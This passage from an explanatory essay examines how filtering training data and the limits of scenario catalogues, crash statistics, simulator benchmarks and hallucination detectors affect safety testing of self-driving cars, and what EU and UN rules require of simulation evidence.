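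Waymo told the regulator that its cars entered closed lanes because they put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a commentary on the July recall, makes the same distinction. A missed closure sign suggests a perception fault, while a wrong ranking of risks suggests a planning fault, though either can put the car in a closed lane.

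The commentary also describes a "seesaw effect", studied by researchers at Tsinghua University and the University of Michigan, in which training makes a driving system safer in some situations and less safe in others. A policy trained hard to avoid stopped cars or debris might learn to use any open space, including the space behind a row of cones. This would fit Waymo's account of misplaced priorities, but the company has not said this happened.

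A world model could still have contributed, for example by rendering cones too faintly or leaving closed lanes empty. To tell, outsiders would need to know whether Waymo tested these software versions on similar closures in simulation, and what the tests predicted. Without that information, the recalls are not evidence for or against an effect of plausibility filtering.

They do show that a known kind of hazard can pass pre-release testing and return after a repair. In another example, Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is investigating whether a software update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the fix.

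A car that passes 3,000 simulated lane closures without a mistake could still have a true failure rate as high as one in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a fleet that meets 2,000 closures a month would make about two mistakes a month. The one-in-1,000 limit holds only if the simulated closures resemble those on the road.

### How developers measure coverage

Developers can use a scenario catalogue to judge whether their tests cover the hazards that matter. The catalogue divides driving into types and records which have been tested. ISO 34502, a 2022 international standard for scenario-based testing, does this for motorway traffic. It combines three kinds of road section, two manoeuvres by the automated car and four by a nearby vehicle, such as cutting in or slowing down, to give 24 basic scenarios. The standard deals separately with problems of perception and vehicle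 control.

A catalogue of scenarios makes gaps easy to see, but each entry covers a wide range of situations. A cut-in at 30 metres and one at 5 metres can count as the same scenario. Testing only one or two examples may also miss the conditions under which a policy starts to fail. The robot benchmark WorldFailBench found that world models predict these conditions poorly.

The number of possible combinations is also a problem. If there are ten features, such as speed, weather and traffic density, and each has five possible values, there are almost ten million combinations. Engineers can cover every *pair* of values with a few dozen tests. But a flooded lane on a fast road at dusk, with a truck close behind, combines four values, so those tests will probably miss it.

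Filtering can make a catalogue look more complete than it is. If engineers build the catalogue by grouping filtered recordings, a type of event that the filter removed gets no entry, and their tests can reach 100% coverage without including it.

Another approach compares the tests with real crash statistics. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano et al., 2022) describes Waymo's version. The company draws test scenarios from human crash data, its own driving and expert analysis. It then compares its software with a model of an alert human driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. If rear-end crashes at junctions are common in the crash data but rare among the tests, engineers know to add more of those scenarios.

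This is the most useful of the three measures for studying filtering, because police records do not pass through a developer's data pipeline. If a filter deleted every apparent collision from the driving logs, the crash statistics would stay the same, and the comparison would reveal the gap as long as the categories were detailed enough.

But crash statistics mainly record the mistakes of human drivers, and automated cars make different ones. The closed-lane incidents behind the November recall caused no collisions, so they would not appear in crash statistics. Drivers also fail to report many minor crashes, and police reports seldom give the exact speeds and distances that a simulator needs.

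A third approach measures how often new types of scenario still turn up. Suppose engineers have sorted n recorded events into types, and N₁ of those types have occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, gives the probability that the next event will be of a new type:

P(new) ≈ N₁ / n

If 30 types have occurred exactly once among 10,000 events, about one event in 330 will be something new. This measure needs no complete list of hazards and gives a good reason to continue collecting data. But it counts a harmless novelty, such as an unusual parade float, the same as a dangerous one. It also depends on how finely engineers divide the types and on future driving resembling past driving, so a company that moves into a snowy city can expect the estimate to fail.

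An anomaly filter distorts this estimate especially badly, because events that have occurred only once are the most likely to look anomalous. If the filter deletes 25 of the 30, the estimate falls from 0.3% to 0.05%, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the data was six times closer to complete. Artefacts inflate the estimate, because every strange tracking fault can look like a new type of event. Engineers should therefore calculate the rate before and after cleaning, and check by hand the single events that account for the difference.

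### When simulated traffic crashes too often

Learned traffic simulators have often produced too many crashes, whereas the concern so far has been that world models predict too few. A simulator that learns by imitating recorded drivers makes small errors at each step. A simulated car may drift towards the next lane and reach a position that few of those drivers were in. The model then has little data on how to recover, so the car drifts further and may crash.

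Filtering could make this worse. Hard braking and sudden swerves often show drivers recovering from a dangerous position, and a strict acceleration limit removes them from the data. A model trained on what remains may learn less about avoiding crashes, so it may crash more often than real drivers do. No study seems to have tested this, but the possibility is a good reason not to assume that removing emergencies always makes a simulator look safer.

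The best-known public test of such simulators is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, launched in 2023. A traffic model receives about one second of recorded traffic and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The benchmark then uses those versions to estimate how likely the real recording would be. It compares speeds, accelerations, distances to other objects, collisions and departures from the road, with extra weight on the last two.

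The collision score is a poor guide to the frequency of real crashes. When a recorded car does not collide, its score is roughly the share of the 32 simulated versions in which it also does not collide. Almost no recorded cars collide, so a simulator in which crashes are impossible gets an almost perfect score. A simulator that produced one crash per 100,000 rollouts would score almost as well, even though it would be far more useful for counting crashes.

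The benchmark does penalise large excesses of crashes. A car that crashes in one of its 32 versions loses about 3% of its collision score. But much smaller excesses are still serious for a safety evaluator. If one car in 1,000 crashes during an eight-second rollout, that is one crash for every 2.2 hours of driving, or about every 110 km at 50 km/h. Human drivers crash far less often.

Waymo has revised the scoring since the first round, adding red-light violations in 2025, so scores from different years are not directly comparable. TrajTok won the 2025 round with an overall realism score of 0.785, and several other models have scored within about 0.001 of it. Differences that small are weak evidence of which model would give the most accurate crash rate.

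NeuralNDE, a simulator described in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023), shows that a learned model can match a real crash rate, at least in one place. A neural network predicts how each vehicle will move. If the predicted moves would lead to a crash, the simulator either allows it, with a certain probability, or uses a second network to change the moves to similar safe ones.

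In NeuralNDE's simulation of a busy roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, vehicles crashed about 1.25 times per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 in reality. The types and severity of the crashes were also close to the real ones.

The agreement is less surprising because the team could adjust the probability of allowing a crash to match real crash records. The design is still sensible, since the simulator learns ordinary driving by imitation and uses outside records to set the frequency of the events that imitation gets wrong. Even if a filter had removed all the crashes from the driving data, those records could still restore the overall crash rate.

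The method still needs reliable crash records for each kind of place engineers want to simulate, and few junctions have enough crashes to provide them. NeuralNDE modelled two roundabouts, one in Michigan and one in Germany, and simulated vehicles as simple moving outlines. Three years later, it remains one of the few learned simulators whose crash rate has been checked against real records. But that check covered human traffic, and an automated car may create conflicts that human drivers do not.

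Developers who try to remove false collisions can easily go too far. If they penalise every overlap during training, or replace every dangerous move with a safe one, they also teach simulated road users to get out of the way. Vista and GEM showed the same fault in the dashcam tests.

### Warnings that a model has left its data

An evaluator would be safer to use if it could warn engineers when its predictions are unreliable. Hansen and Wang developed such warnings in a June 2026 study, where they also found three kinds of hallucination, which they define as output that looks plausible but has departed from reality.

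In one kind of error, the model misrepresents the scene before it predicts anything. When shown a new maze, it may put the player and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data. A driving model might similarly redraw an unusual row of cones as a familiar open lane. In a second kind, the model ignores the action it receives. In the third, impossible events occur during a rollout, such as a ball in the video game Pong jumping back into play after a point.

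Hansen and Wang use three signals to detect these errors, none of which requires labelled examples or further training. The simplest takes the model's internal code for a predicted frame, ẑ, turns it into a picture and encodes the picture again:

u = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖

If the model can represent the scene well, the code should come back almost unchanged. A large difference suggests that the prediction contains something unlike the training data. A second signal measures how much the predicted frame still changes in the later steps of generation. A third measures how much the results differ when the prediction is repeated with different random numbers.

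Hansen and Wang compared the signals with actual errors in about 9,000 short sequences that the model had not trained on. All three signals rose with the error. Since the errors clustered where the data was thin, they conclude that hallucination is mainly a problem of data coverage. The 20 largest tasks supplied 26% of the frames, and the 20 smallest only 0.7%. When they sampled tasks equally during further training, all three signals improved.

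These tests used games and simulated robots, and the gaps came from how the researchers had collected the data, not from a plausibility filter. The signals should still help with some filters. For example, if a filter removed every night recording, a night scene would be unfamiliar and would probably trigger a warning.

They would work much less well where a filter removed only the bad outcomes. In the earlier example of a swerving cyclist, the situation stayed familiar while the learned collision probability fell from 50% to 9%. Repeated predictions would then agree more than they should, which would weaken the warning where the model underestimates the risk. If each prediction counts as 1 for a collision and 0 for an escape, the variance should be 0.25, but in the filtered model it is only about 0.08.

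A lot of movement in a scene also raises all three signals, even when the prediction is accurate. Hansen and Wang adjust for this by dividing each signal by the average amount of movement in the task. That works between tasks, but most driving is calm, so an average over all driving may be too low to adjust for the movement in an emergency. A violent swerve could trigger a false warning, and an engineer who discarded every rollout with a warning would again filter out hazards.

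*MEND* (2026) also tries to repair the error. It defines a rollout as free of hallucination if the real environment could have reached every predicted state. Its detector scores each prediction, and a second component finds the suspicious parts of the image. The system can then move those parts step by step towards states it classifies as valid, or save the prediction so that developers can retrain the model later.

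For a safety evaluator, keeping the original prediction is more cautious than repairing it. Suppose the detector learned what is valid from recordings without crashes. If the world model correctly predicts that two cars will collide, the repair could move them apart, making the video look more normal and removing the crash from the count. Engineers who keep the original prediction can check it against a physics-based simulator or a record of a similar crash.

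Hansen and Wang also use their signals to decide what data to collect. Their system simulates several possible sequences of actions, picks the one with the strongest warning and carries it out in the real environment. This is harmless in a video game. A car company could not send its cars into the most unpredictable situations on public roads, but it could reproduce some of them on a test track.

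### What the rules ask of simulation evidence

Regulators accept simulation as evidence of safety if the manufacturer shows that the simulator is credible. In the European Union, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on the approval of fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to show what their simulation tools can do, how accurately they reproduce real data, that the data and algorithms are sound, and that the tools suit the intended tests. The people who use the tools must also have the right skills.

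The regulation requires a manufacturer to document the data it used to validate its models, show that this data covers the functions it wants to simulate, and explain how it fitted the models to measurements. The manufacturer must also consider how data quality, including coverage and sensor errors, affects the uncertainty of the results. These requirements suit a conventional simulator, in which engineers adjust a limited number of settings such as tyre grip. In a learned world model, the training data determines almost everything, so the same requirements should apply to that data.

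The regulation does not expressly require manufacturers to disclose which recordings they deleted from training data, or why. An assessor could probably ask about these deletions under the headings of data quality and coverage. But a manufacturer could describe its final dataset in detail without mentioning what a plausibility filter had removed.

UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways, takes a similar approach. It lets manufacturers use simulation, especially for situations that are hard to create on a test track or in real traffic. Manufacturers must show that the simulator is valid for the situation concerned and compare its results with physical tests.

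That comparison is hardest for the most dangerous events, because nobody can safely stage high-speed crashes with real people. A manufacturer might compare mostly mild manoeuvres and then rely on the simulator for severe ones. In the weather experiments, tests on ordinary weather likewise did not reveal that strong storms were missing from the training data.

ISO 34502, a voluntary standard, instead bases its assessment on which dangerous situations are reasonably foreseeable and whether a competent and careful human driver could prevent a crash in them. Engineers can use recorded traffic to decide how close a foreseeable cut-in may be, or how hard a car ahead may brake, so cleaning that data can influence the tests even if no world model is involved. If a filter has removed all braking above 4 m/s², harder braking may appear unforeseeable, and the test range will stop too low. The standard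 does not require a public account of such filtering.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to filling this gap, because Article 10 requires developers of high-risk AI systems to manage how they prepare their data, including how they clean it. However, the Act leaves most requirements for vehicles to existing vehicle-approval laws, so Article 10 does not apply directly to a self-driving car. The European Commission must take requirements like Article 10's into account when it writes new vehicle rules about AI safety components. A world model that engineers use only for testing might still fall outside those rules, because it is not part of the car.

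A disclosure requirement could be fairly modest. The manufacturer would list the rules that removed training data, state how many recordings each one removed, and keep a sample of those recordings for the assessor. The sample could be drawn partly at random, but it would have to include many apparent collisions and emergency manoeuvres, since a purely random one might contain none. An assessor who found real near-crashes in it could ask the manufacturer to restore them and rerun the safety tests.
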